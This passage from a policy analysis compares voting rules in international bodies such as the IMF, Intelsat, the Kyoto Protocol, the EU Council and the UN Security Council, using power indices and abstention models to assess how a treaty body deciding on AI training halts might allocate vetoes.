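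The subscriptions are guided by a formula based on the size of a country's economy, its openness, the variability of its trade and capital flows, and its reserves. Every member also receives an equal number of "basic votes", which make up about 5% of the total. A trigger body could copy this to help small states. In the example where one power has 75 votes, China has 15 and ten other states have one each, distributing 5% of the total equally would raise each of the ten from 1% to almost 1.4%. The basic votes would hardly affect the large powers. China could block a decision alone if the required majority were above 85.3%, instead of 85%.

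Changes to subscriptions at the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes, and the United States had 16.52%, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019). The United States is the only member with more than 15%, so it is the only one with a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* notes that the United States also has a unique veto over some major decisions at development banks.

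Petróczy writes that the United States' power index falls steeply as the majority required for a decision rises, and cites Leech's finding that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions.

The veto also makes the shares hard to correct. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that reapplying the formula used in 2010 would give China more than seven additional percentage points. The United States would lose around 2.5 points, leaving it with about 14% and no veto. But such a change needs 85% of the votes, so the United States would have to agree to it. The latest planned increase in subscriptions would not change the voting shares, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

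A government can delay a change even after voting for it. The previous reform, agreed in 2010, took effect only in 2016, largely because the American government and Congress struggled for five years to agree on the package.

A trigger body would also need data that is harder to get than the IMF's and goes out of date faster. The IMF knows exactly how much each member has paid because the members pay it directly, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the world's AI chips. The IMF can also use old data, since economies change slowly. In September 2025 it published formula data that ran through 2023, a delay of about twenty months (IMF, 2025). With AI chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, data that old would cover only about a fifth of the computing power sold to date.

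### Intelsat: a veto and a sixty-day clock

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, is a closer match in one respect, because the United States could have built the system alone. Forethought suggests that the United States preferred an international organisation for good publicity and gave up some control in return. Members had votes in proportion to their use of the satellites, which also determined how much they invested.

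Under the original interim agreements, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required at least some European support. After sixty days without a decision, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European votes. The Europeans could therefore only delay a decision, whereas the American veto had no time limit. The permanent agreements later replaced this arrangement with a two-thirds rule.

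With 75 votes for the United States, 15 for China and one for each of the ten other states, the same rule would give China a temporary veto but would not stop the United States from blocking a finding. For the first sixty days, the United States would need China's votes to reach 12.5, because the other states have ten between them. China could use that time to argue against a finding or bargain over it. After sixty days, the United States could reach 8.5 without China, but only by winning over nine of the ten other states.

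Intelsat's members wanted the organisation to provide a service, so the heaviest user had a strong interest in making it work. In a trigger body, the member with the most compute would have the most to lose from a halt. Intelsat could also measure use of its own satellites, whereas a trigger body would have to measure computing power on chips that belong to private companies and governments.

### The Kyoto Protocol: how Russia became indispensable

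The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, used weights to decide whether the treaty would start at all. The treaty record of the United Nations gives the rule. At least 55 countries had to ratify, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. (The Montreal Protocol on ozone used weights based on consumption in a voting rule.)

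The official table in UNFCCC's *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1997) gives the United States 36.1% of those emissions, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%. Blocking the treaty required more than 45%, so no country could block it alone. Even if the United States and Japan had both stayed out, the other countries would have held just over 55%, barely enough for the treaty to take effect.

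The United States signed in 1998 but never ratified. The other countries together had 63.9%, only 8.9 points more than required, so Russia now had a veto. Japan's share was slightly too small to give it one. When Australia, with 2.1%, also stayed out, the margin shrank to 6.8 points, and Japan and Germany gained vetoes too.

Japan and Germany ratified in 2002. By July 2003, when Switzerland followed, the countries that had ratified accounted for 44.4% of the counted emissions, and only Russia could realistically supply the rest needed for the Protocol to enter into force. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the Protocol entered into force ninety days later. Russia's share of emissions had not changed since 1997, but it gained a veto because other countries stayed out. A calculation that assumed full membership would not have shown that veto.

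The shares were fixed and based on the countries' own reports. The table covered only the 34 countries that had reported by 11 December 1997, and it left out emissions from land use because countries had reported them in different ways. Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovenia had emissions limits under the Protocol but were not in the table, so their ratifications added nothing towards the 55%. But no country could gain weight later by emitting more, and the figures were needed for only one decision.

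A halt treaty could use compute in the same way, for entry into force only, and give each member one vote on findings. The treaty then could not take effect among a few countries with hardly any chips while the main developers stayed outside, as might happen with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which needs only three ratifications. With the United States holding 72% of compute, China 10% and ten other countries 1.8% each, requiring ratification by countries with 55% of compute would make the United States indispensable but not China. Requiring more than 90% would make both indispensable, but any six of the other ten could then also block the treaty. Once the treaty was in force, the two large powers could still lose a vote on a finding, and each would have to decide before ratifying whether it could accept that.

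## Requiring more than one majority

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only when enough countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for enough emissions. This kind of rule, which requires a motion to pass one test that counts members and another that weighs them, is called a double majority. Other treaties divide their members into chambers, which are groups with shared interests, and require a motion to pass in every chamber.

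A trigger body might want a double majority to get the advantages of both simpler rules: wide support for a finding, and a halt that covers most of the world's chips.

Requiring a second majority can give opponents more ways to block a finding. Under a double majority, a coalition needs to make only one of the two tests fail, however weak it is on the other. Adding a test can therefore create a veto but never remove one, and the body's power to act can only fall or stay the same. If a treaty instead lets a motion pass by meeting *either* of two tests, opponents have to block both.

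### Eight members and 60% of compute

Suppose a finding needs yes votes from at least eight of the twelve members, and the members voting yes must together hold at least 60% of compute. The shares are again 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 1% for each of the ten other states.

The United States has a veto because the other eleven members together have only 25% of compute. If the United States votes yes, the compute test is met. The finding then passes if any seven other members also vote yes, so China's vote counts no more than that of a state with a fifteenth of its chips.

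The United States has a swing whenever at least seven of the other members vote yes, which happens in 330 + 165 + 55 + 11 + 1 = 562 ways. Each other member has a swing when the United States and exactly six of the remaining ten vote yes, which happens in 210 ways. The swings total 562 + 11 × 210 = 2,872, so the normalised Banzhaf index is 19.6% for the United States and 7.3% for each other member, including China. The Shapley–Shubik figures are 41.7% and 5.3%. A treaty could get the same result from a single vote by giving the United States five votes and each other member one, and setting the quota at 12 of 16.

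The figure of 60% hardly matters. The United States and seven of the ten small states hold 82% of compute, so setting the compute test anywhere from 26% to 82% would leave everyone's power unchanged.

China's share starts to matter at a threshold of 83%, where the United States needs eight of the ten small states, instead of seven, to pass a finding without China. At 85% the United States needs all ten, and at 86% China has a veto.

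| Test added to the eight votes | Who has a veto | United States | China | Each other state | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 19.4% |
| 60% of compute | The United States | 19.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| 83% of compute | The United States | 18.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| 86% of compute | Both | 19.0% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The last row repeats the two-veto rule. A Chinese negotiator who accepted "a majority of members and a majority of compute" as even-handed would give the United States a veto and get nothing in return.

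The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, has a very similar rule. Under its founding instrument, a decision put to a formal vote in its Council needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that provide 60% of the contributions. Sixty per cent of twelve is 7.2, which rounds up to eight, so the twelve-member example uses the Facility's rule with chips in place of money. Donors who provide more than 40% of the money can block a decision, but they could also withhold money from a programme, so the weighted test mostly gives them a power they already have. A government with most of the world's chips is in much the same position. The Council votes only if it can't reach consensus, and in practice it decides by consensus.

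### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies a double majority to AI. MacAskill proposes a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project is not a body that rules on capability triggers, but its members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside it, so its voting rule would determine who could train those models and when. The note is labelled "work-in-progress", and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

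The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

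Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. The draft treaty in the note's appendix requires the project's approval for other training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The treaty's list of major decisions includes neither that approval nor a change to the limit, so the United States could apparently decide both alone.

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. The United States could block alone through its share of the votes, but it would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. All eight other founders together would bring it to 67%, just enough to pass. If those eight held equal shares and only five agreed, it would have about 61% and would need more than five points from later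 members.

Companies could buy equity too, but only countries would vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project rescaled the remaining votes to add up to 100%, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. Companies would need to hold at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen. But the United States would also pass the test alone on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%, if the project counted only issued equity.

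The draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity and denies them to companies, but it has no rule for rescaling the remaining votes. It is also unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. MacAskill would give board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and few if any would get that much from the reserve. The table gives the American position on the two-thirds test under each reading, assuming companies hold all 23%.

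| | The reserved 10% carries votes | The reserved 10% carries no votes |
|---|---|---|
| Votes rescaled | Has 67.5% and passes the test alone | Has 77.6% and passes the test alone |
| Votes not rescaled | Needs 14.7 of the other 25 points | Needs 14.7 of the other 15 points |

In the bottom right-hand case, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision alone. The same treaty text could therefore let the United States meet this test without any other member's vote or require it to win nearly all of them.

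Under the founders' test, the United States would still need the support of five other founders even if it held 67.5% of the votes. But the test appears only in the main text of the note, and the draft treaty requires just two-thirds of the vote for major decisions. If the project also rescaled the votes, the United States could decide everything alone under the treaty, including how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend it.

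MacAskill would back up the votes with hardware. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and decrypting them would require the agreement of six of the nine founders. Four founders could then keep a model locked even if the United States had outvoted them. The note doesn't specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, nobody could block a sudden halt.

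According to Forethought's overview of voting structures, the original Intelsat's permanent agreements let members change the treaty with two-thirds of the states and two-thirds of the investment, or with 85% of the states whatever their investment. The second route meant the heaviest investors could be outvoted. In the twelve-member example, 85% means eleven members. Adding that route to the rule of eight members and 60% of compute creates only one new winning coalition, everyone except the United States. This removes the American veto, although the American Banzhaf index falls only from 19.6% to 19.5%.

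### The EU Council: four members to block

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states adopt laws. Under the rule described in the Council's *Qualified majority*, a law needs the support of at least 55% of the states, which is 15, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. If the law was not proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 states. A blocking coalition must also include at least four states. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain that this makes it harder for a few large states to stop a proposal together.

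Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, write the rule as three games:

*v* = (*v*₁ ∧ *v*₂) ∨ *v*₃

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The first game is the population test, and the second requires at least 15 states. Any 24 states win the third, because at most three can then object.

Any thirteen EU states can block by number alone, and the thirteen smallest have less than 10% of the population. Germany and France have 33.75% between them. Denmark's 1.31% would take them past the 35% needed to block on population, but they would still need a fourth state. Malta, with 0.12%, would be enough.

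The four-member condition disqualifies only 21 coalitions, out of more than 67 million that can block, so researchers usually leave it out when calculating power indices. Omitting it is reasonable for an index but would be a mistake in a list of who can block. Germany belongs to 19 of the 21, and 14 consist of Germany, France and one other state.

The same condition would have a much larger effect in a trigger body, because compute is far more concentrated than Europe's population. In the twelve-member example with the 60% compute test, the condition would also let any nine members pass a finding, so the United States would need three partners to block one. Its Banzhaf index would fall from 19.6% to 15.0%, and the body's power to act would rise from 13.7% to 15.4%. This could be a reasonable compromise if the United States insisted on extra weight and the others refused it a veto, though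 an American government that expected to be isolated would see little value in it.

Petróczy and Csató also tested how the thresholds affect the Council's power to act, which is 13.2% under the present rule. They measured each country's power with the Shapley–Shubik index.

| States needed | Population needed | Power to act | Largest relative loss of power by any country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 65% | 13.2% | none (present rule) |
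| 14 | 61% | 20.8% | 2.0% (Spain) |
| 13 | 57% | 30.1% | 3.2% (Germany) |
| 17 | 72% | 4.2% | 3.2% (Austria) |

The Council could thus more than double the share of combinations that pass while leaving each country's share of power almost unchanged. A body's designers can change how hard it is for the body to act with little effect on how its members share power, provided they move both thresholds together. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60%. Although this would lower the population threshold by five points, it would raise the state threshold by five, to 17 states, and cut the power to act to 8.4%.

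Double majorities can also make the two power indices rank members differently, which never happens under a single weighted vote. Kovács and colleagues treated the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia as a bloc that always votes together. The bloc has more power than Germany by the Banzhaf index but less by Shapley–Shubik. It has four votes to Germany's one when states are counted, but a smaller population. Negotiators who compare blocs under a double majority should therefore look at both indices.

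Enlargement can also shift the balance between the tests. According to Kovács and colleagues, if six Western Balkan countries joined the EU, its population would grow by only 3.9%, but the number of states needed would rise from 15 to 19. Power would shift from the largest members to the smallest. A trigger body that admitted many states with few chips would likely see a similar shift.

EU ministers regularly vote under this rule, so a double majority can work. But the EU has advantages that a trigger body would lack. Population is easy to measure and changes slowly, and its members accept a common court.

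### Chambers in the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, the regulator of deep-sea mining, divides most of its 36-member Council into chambers. The 1994 agreement creates three chambers of four members each, one for large consumers of the minerals, one for large investors in seabed mining, and one for large exporters of the same minerals from land. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth chamber.

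If consensus fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. When all 36 members vote, 13 votes against are enough to block a decision, but so are the votes of three of the four members of the investors' chamber, even if the other 33 members are in favour.

According to UNCLOS Debate, a website on the law of the sea, chambers were meant to protect minorities while every country kept one vote, and the Nixon administration first advocated the idea in 1970. The agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the country that had the largest economy when the Law of the Sea Convention took effect, which was the United States. With that seat, the United States could block a decision if two of the other three consumers voted with it. It has never joined, so a reserved seat in a chamber may not be enough to bring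 in a large power.

Who can block a finding depends on whether each chamber must support it or merely not oppose it. Suppose that in the twelve-member example the United States, China and two other states with many chips form one chamber, the remaining eight states form another, and a finding still needs eight votes overall. If a finding fails only when a majority of a chamber *opposes* it, as in the Seabed Authority, blocking it within the first chamber takes three of the four members. That rule removes just 37 of the 794 winning coalitions. If a finding needs a majority *in favour* in each chamber, any two members of the first chamber can block it, including the United States and China together, and so can any four members of the second. This rule leaves only 465 winning coalitions.

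When a chamber must be unanimous, every member has a veto. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in the text quoted by Schouten and colleagues, allows an amendment only with a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 seats. If a trigger treaty had a similar amendment rule, its first definition of a dangerous capability would probably be permanent.

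Once the Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless the Council votes to reject it, as challenge inspections do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rejection requires two-thirds of the members present and voting and a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investors can save a plan by voting for it, even if the other 34 members vote against it. If the Council makes no decision within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

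For a trigger body, the equivalent would be a technical panel whose finding took effect unless every chamber voted to reject it. Two worried members of a four-member chamber could then keep a halt in place. If the panel instead cleared training runs, two members with large AI industries could just as easily keep any clearance in force.

A decision may also have to pass through two bodies. Wolfrum (1995) notes that many questions in the Seabed Authority need one organ to propose a decision and another to take it. The Assembly, where all members sit, can act on budgets and on anything within the Council's powers only after the Council makes a recommendation. Three investors can therefore prevent a final Assembly vote on these questions by blocking the recommendation in the Council.

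### The Montreal Protocol drops its weighted test

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, allows its parties to tighten the controls on a listed substance by an "adjustment". Originally, if consensus failed, an adjustment needed a weighted double majority, meaning two-thirds of the parties present and voting, who together had to account for at least half of the consumption of the controlled substances. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of the developing countries with low consumption, known as Article 5 parties, and of all the other parties.

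Under the first rule, a few heavy users could block an adjustment if they accounted for more than half of consumption. The second rule took that power away from individual heavy users and gave it to developed and developing countries as groups. The largest user has the same vote as any other country in its group, and blocking an adjustment takes half of the countries voting in either group or more than a third of all countries voting.

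For a trigger body, a similar change would replace the compute test with a requirement that both of the chambers described above, one with four members and one with eight, vote in favour. The United States would lose its veto. Its Banzhaf index would be 11.1%, the same as China's, and each of the eight states with few chips would have 7.0%. The power to act would be 11.4%, slightly lower than the 13.7% under the compute test, because more small coalitions could block.

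With group majorities, the body would not have to measure compute every year, but someone would still have to decide which group each country belongs to. The Protocol draws the line at 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person per year, but disputes over classification have still arisen. In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on whether to classify the State of Palestine as an Article 5 party, with reservations from the United States and Israel, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

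The first version of the Protocol also used a double majority to protect controls instead of obstructing them. In a copy of the early text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), a 50% cut in the main group of substances applies automatically unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decide otherwise. A treaty could schedule a halt in the same way, to apply unless eight of the twelve members, together holding two-thirds of compute, cancelled it. The United States could then keep the halt in force alone, but would need seven other members to end it.

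Adjustments take effect automatically, whereas amendments bind only countries that ratify them. The adjustment procedure is therefore a good model for revising a capability threshold, which would need frequent changes. The parties have used it many times, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and later.

The Protocol's parties have never had to count votes to tighten controls. The Protocol allows a vote only "as a last resort", in the text reproduced by METI, Japan's industry ministry. When a vote over a committee seat looked possible in July 2026, an official told delegates it would be the first time in the Protocol's 40-year history that the parties had failed to find consensus, according to a meeting report by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The record is good evidence that governments can keep tightening controls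 under such a rule, but poor evidence of what happens when a determined minority tries to block. Countries that expect to lose a vote may give way beforehand, or the parties may propose only what everyone will accept.

The disputed seat was on the ten-member Implementation Committee, which deals with countries that break the rules. In November 2025 the Eastern European states could not agree on a candidate. Russia nominated itself in June 2026, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2026), and Uzbekistan also put itself forward. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that on 14 July the group settled on Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan said it had withdrawn, and the parties elected the committee's new members without a vote. Until then, the committee had been unable to meet because it was incomplete, according to the Earth Negotiations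 Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026), so a disagreement within one regional group had stopped its work for months even though no country had a veto.

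## Counting abstentions and absences

The power indices calculated so far assume that every member votes yes or no. Governments can also abstain or stay away, and on divisive questions many do. A yes–no model usually treats abstentions and absences as no votes. That is accurate when a decision needs a fixed number of yes votes and nobody has a veto, because a missing yes then has the same effect as a no. It is wrong for the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can abstain without using its veto, and for any body that counts only yes and no votes, where an abstention can lower the number of yes votes needed.

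Nearly all scholars of voting power overlooked abstention for decades. Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, pointed out that the literature described the Security Council and the US legislature as if their members could not abstain. They suspected that people who work with a yes–no model stop noticing abstention in the rules they read. Felsenthal and Machover (2001) tested this in *Misreporting rules* by checking introductory politics textbooks, whose writers did not use such a model. The textbooks often made the same mistake, so the test was inconclusive, but it did rule out the explanation that abstentions are too rare to matter.

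### Swings with three choices

*Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) added abstention as a third choice alongside yes and no. In a ternary voting game, the rule determines whether a proposal passes for each way the members can divide among the three choices.

A yes vote gives a motion the most support, an abstention gives less, and a no vote gives the least. A member has a swing if lowering its support by one step, from yes to abstain or from abstain to no, would make a passing motion fail. For any set of votes by the other members, at most one of these steps can change the result, so no case counts twice. The absolute Banzhaf measure is then the number of swings divided by 3ⁿ⁻¹ instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹.

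In 2003 Josep Freixas and William Zwicker extended the idea to (*j*, *k*) games, in which each member chooses one of *j* ordered levels of support and the body reaches one of *k* ordered results. An ordinary yes–no vote is a (2, 2) game, and adding abstention makes it a (3, 2) game. A trigger body's vote would be a (3, 3) game if members could vote yes, vote no or abstain, and the body could respond to a test with no action, closer monitoring or a halt.

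### A body of five

Suppose a body has two permanent members and three ordinary ones. A decision needs three yes votes, and it fails if either permanent member votes no.

In the yes–no model, both permanent members and at least one of the three ordinary members must vote yes. A permanent member has a swing when the other permanent member and at least one ordinary member vote yes. This happens in 7 of the 16 ways the other four can vote. An ordinary member has a swing in only one case, when both permanent members vote yes and the other two ordinary members vote no, so a permanent member has seven times the power of an ordinary one.

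With abstention, the other four members can vote in 81 ways. A permanent member's swings depend on what the other permanent member does:

- If it votes yes, at least one of the three ordinary members must also vote yes. The three can vote in 27 ways, and 8 of those contain no yes vote, which leaves 19.
- If it abstains, at least two of the three must vote yes, which can happen in 7 ways.
- If it votes no, the motion fails whatever anyone else does.

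That makes 26 swings out of 81. In 18 of them, exactly two other members vote yes, so a permanent member can defeat the motion by abstaining. The permanent member has to vote no only in the remaining 8.

An ordinary member has a swing when exactly two of the other four vote yes and neither permanent member votes no. If both yes votes come from the permanent members, the other two ordinary members can each abstain or vote no, which gives 4 ways. If one comes from a permanent member and one from an ordinary member, there are 8 ways. If both come from ordinary members while the permanent members abstain, there is 1 way. The total is 13 of the 81 ways the other four can vote, so a permanent member has only twice the power of an ordinary one.

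Both permanent members keep their vetoes. The gap in voting power between them and the ordinary members narrows because an ordinary member's vote can now decide the result even when a permanent member abstains.

### How likely is an abstention?

Counting all 81 cases equally assumes that each member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain. Equal odds for yes and no are reasonable because rewording a motion as its opposite swaps the two, but no such rewording swaps abstention with either. In *Response to Braham and Steffen*, Machover concedes that a one-third chance of abstaining has no solid justification beyond its mathematical simplicity and seems unrealistically high. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) notes that abstention is rather rare in some legislatures and considerably more common in others.

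The table gives the absolute Banzhaf measures in the five-member body for different chances of abstaining, with yes and no always equally likely.

| Chance that a member abstains | Permanent member | Ordinary member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.8% | 6.3% | 7.0 |
| 10% | 41.8% | 10.8% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 38.4% | 14.1% | 2.7 |
| 33.3% | 32.1% | 16.0% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 22.3% | 14.5% | 1.5 |

The yes–no model overstates the gap even when abstention is uncommon. At a 10% abstention rate, the ratio is just over half the yes–no model's figure of seven. Anyone using these numbers in a negotiation should state the abstention rate they assumed.

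The last row corresponds to a different model of abstention, by Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen, in which a member first chooses whether to take part and then how to vote. If both choices are coin tosses, half the members abstain, which Machover considers perhaps even less realistic than a third. He accepts both models as legitimate. The two-stage model suits a member that stays away, while the ternary game suits one that attends and declares an abstention.

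### Abstention in the Security Council

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can abstain without blocking a substantive resolution, although Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". At the San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter, the future permanent members gave the impression that all five would have to vote yes, according to Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*. But in April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain, explaining that a no vote would make its adoption impossible, and the Council treated the resolution as adopted. Dozens of similar cases followed. In 1971 the International Court of Justice confirmed the practice in an advisory opinion on Namibia, noting that a permanent member that wants to block a resolution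 has only to vote no.

The Council later extended this treatment to permanent members that were present but did not take part in the vote, and then to absent ones. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council and so could not veto its resolutions on the Korean War.

A resolution can even pass without a yes vote from any permanent member. In December 1973, ten members voted for a resolution on a Middle East peace conference, while four permanent members abstained and China did not participate. This was impossible before the 1965 enlargement because there were too few elected members to reach the quota alone. In January 2020, a resolution extending aid deliveries into Syria passed with France as the only permanent member voting in favor.

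Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting power in the UN Security Council*, calculated the effect on power. They gave each permanent member three equally likely choices (yes, no or abstain) and each elected member two (yes or no), because an elected member's abstention always has the same effect as a no. The fifteen members can then vote in 3⁵ × 2¹⁰ = 248,832 ways, and a resolution passes in 9,949 of them.

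| Measure | Yes–no model | Permanent members can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 2.59% | 4.00% |
| Absolute Banzhaf, each permanent member | 5.18% | 7.81% |
| Absolute Banzhaf, each elected member | 0.51% | 2.41% |
| Published Banzhaf index, each permanent member | 16.7% | 10.4% |
| Published Banzhaf index, each elected member | 1.65% | 4.8% |
| Power to prevent, each permanent member | 100% | 100% |
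| Power to prevent, each elected member | 9.9% | 30.2% |

An elected member has nearly five times as much absolute power as in the yes–no model. The published index understates the gap between permanent and elected members because it is based on raw numbers of swings, 6,476 for a permanent member and 3,003 for an elected one, which come from different totals. The other fourteen members can vote in 82,944 ways if the member being measured is permanent and 124,416 ways if it is elected. Shares based on the absolute measures are 12.4% for a permanent member and 3.8% for an elected one, a ratio of 3.2 instead of 2.2. If all fifteen members have three equally likely choices, the totals are equal and the ratio is about 2.0.

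Counting abstentions also changes the measured effect of the 1965 enlargement. In the yes–no model, an elected member's absolute Banzhaf measure rose slightly. By Felsenthal and Machover's method, it fell from 2.7% to 2.4%, while a permanent member's rose from 7.4% to 7.8%. Junn had criticized the reform on the basis of the Shapley–Shubik index alone, and the fall in the elected members' measure supports that criticism.

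### One vote, several denominators

In late November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI but would give no one the power to halt anything. The United States and the European Union objected to it.

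The 79 yes votes were 58% of the 136 votes cast, but came from only 43% of the 183 countries that took part. The draft passed because Assembly committees need only a simple majority of votes cast. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026), reported 42 abstentions instead of 47, which would raise the 43% to 44% but would not change the result under any of the rules below.

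The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, is a closer parallel to a trigger body. In June 2025 it found that Iran had not complied with its obligations to cooperate with nuclear inspections. Governments made the decision, but they relied on a technical report by the Agency's staff. Diplomats reported 19 votes in favour, 3 against and 11 abstentions, while 2 of the 35 members did not vote. The table compares the two votes under different rules.

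| Yes votes required | UN committee, 79 in favour | IAEA Board, 19 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 69, passes | 12, passes |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 91, fails | 15, passes |
| Majority of members taking part | 92, fails | 17, passes |
| Majority of all members | 97, fails | 18, passes |
| Two-thirds of members taking part | 122, fails | 22, fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129, fails | 24, fails |

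The finding on Iran won 86% of the votes cast, but only one vote more than it would have needed for a majority of the whole Board. If the rules had required two-thirds of all members, as a trigger body's might, the finding would have fallen five votes short even though only three governments voted against it. In these two votes, 26% and 33% of the participants abstained, so Machover's figure of one third may be roughly right for a controversial finding.

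The denominator also changes each member's power. *Kolmen strategian äänestyspelien ominaisuuksia*, a Finnish paper on three-choice voting games, examines how swings arise under a majority of votes cast and under a fixed majority of all voters. In a body of three members with one vote each, if a motion needs two yes votes, a member has a swing when exactly one of the other two votes yes, which happens in 4 of the 9 ways those two can vote. If the motion needs only more yes votes than no votes, the member has a swing in 5 of the 9. Under this second rule, for example, if one of the others votes yes and the other abstains, the third member can defeat the motion by voting no but not by abstaining.

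The choice of denominator may come up again over the Russian draft, which Kommersant said would go to the full General Assembly in December. Under the UN Charter, Assembly decisions on "important questions" need two-thirds of the votes cast, and a simple majority can add new categories of important question. If the same countries voted the same way on the draft itself, its 57 opponents could defeat it under a two-thirds rule. But to adopt that rule over the votes of the 79 supporters, they would first need at least 23 of the 47 abstainers to join them.

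### Avoiding blame and blocking

A government with a veto may abstain because it dislikes a decision but does not want to be responsible for stopping it. In November 2025 Russia opposed an American draft resolution on Gaza. It dropped its veto threat after Arab states and the Palestinian Authority backed an amended text, according to Consortium News' *UN Security Council Gives US ‘Mandate’ Over Palestine* (2025). Russia and China abstained, and the resolution passed.

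The United States or China might want the same option in a trigger body. Suppose a finding in the twelve-member example needs eight yes votes and fails if either of them votes no. If both vote yes, six of the other ten states must also vote yes, so five of those states can block the finding by withholding their votes. If both abstain, eight of the ten must vote yes, so three can block it.

| United States and China | Yes votes needed from the other ten | Others needed to block |
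|---|---|---|
| Both vote yes | 6 | 5 |
| One votes yes, one abstains | 7 | 4 |
| Both abstain | 8 | 3 |

If abstentions don't block a finding, an American government could abstain to let a finding against an American company pass without endorsing it. If the treaty instead required both countries to vote yes, an abstention would block the finding, just as a no vote would. Negotiators can settle this by writing either "with the affirmative votes of" or "with no vote against by" the two countries. The UN Charter's phrase "concurring votes" left the question to later practice.

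Abstaining can also block a decision without anyone taking the blame for a veto. Sievers and Daws record that China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom all abstained on a 1993 draft resolution on Bosnia, which failed because it got too few yes votes. In Felsenthal and Machover's count, a permanent member could defeat a resolution by abstaining in 3,003 of its 6,476 swings. Any rule with a fixed quota gives ordinary members the same opportunity. Under the eight-vote rule, a state that abstains withholds its support just as it would by voting no, but it can tell its voters and allies that it took no side.

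When the rule counts only votes cast, opponents who abstain to avoid blame can lose their power to block a finding. If seven of the twelve members vote for a finding and five vote against, it falls short of two-thirds. If two of the five abstain instead, seven votes out of ten are enough. Abstentions also lowered the number of votes needed in 2018, when members of the chemical weapons watchdog voted to let it name attackers.

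If a body needs a quorum, enough members can also block a decision by staying away. The IAEA Board needs two-thirds of its 35 members, or 24, for a quorum. In the vote on Iran, the three opponents and eleven abstainers could have prevented a quorum by staying away together, leaving at most 21 members. By attending, the abstainers helped make the finding possible. The World AI Cooperation Organization's quorum would also give its members the option of staying away to block a decision.

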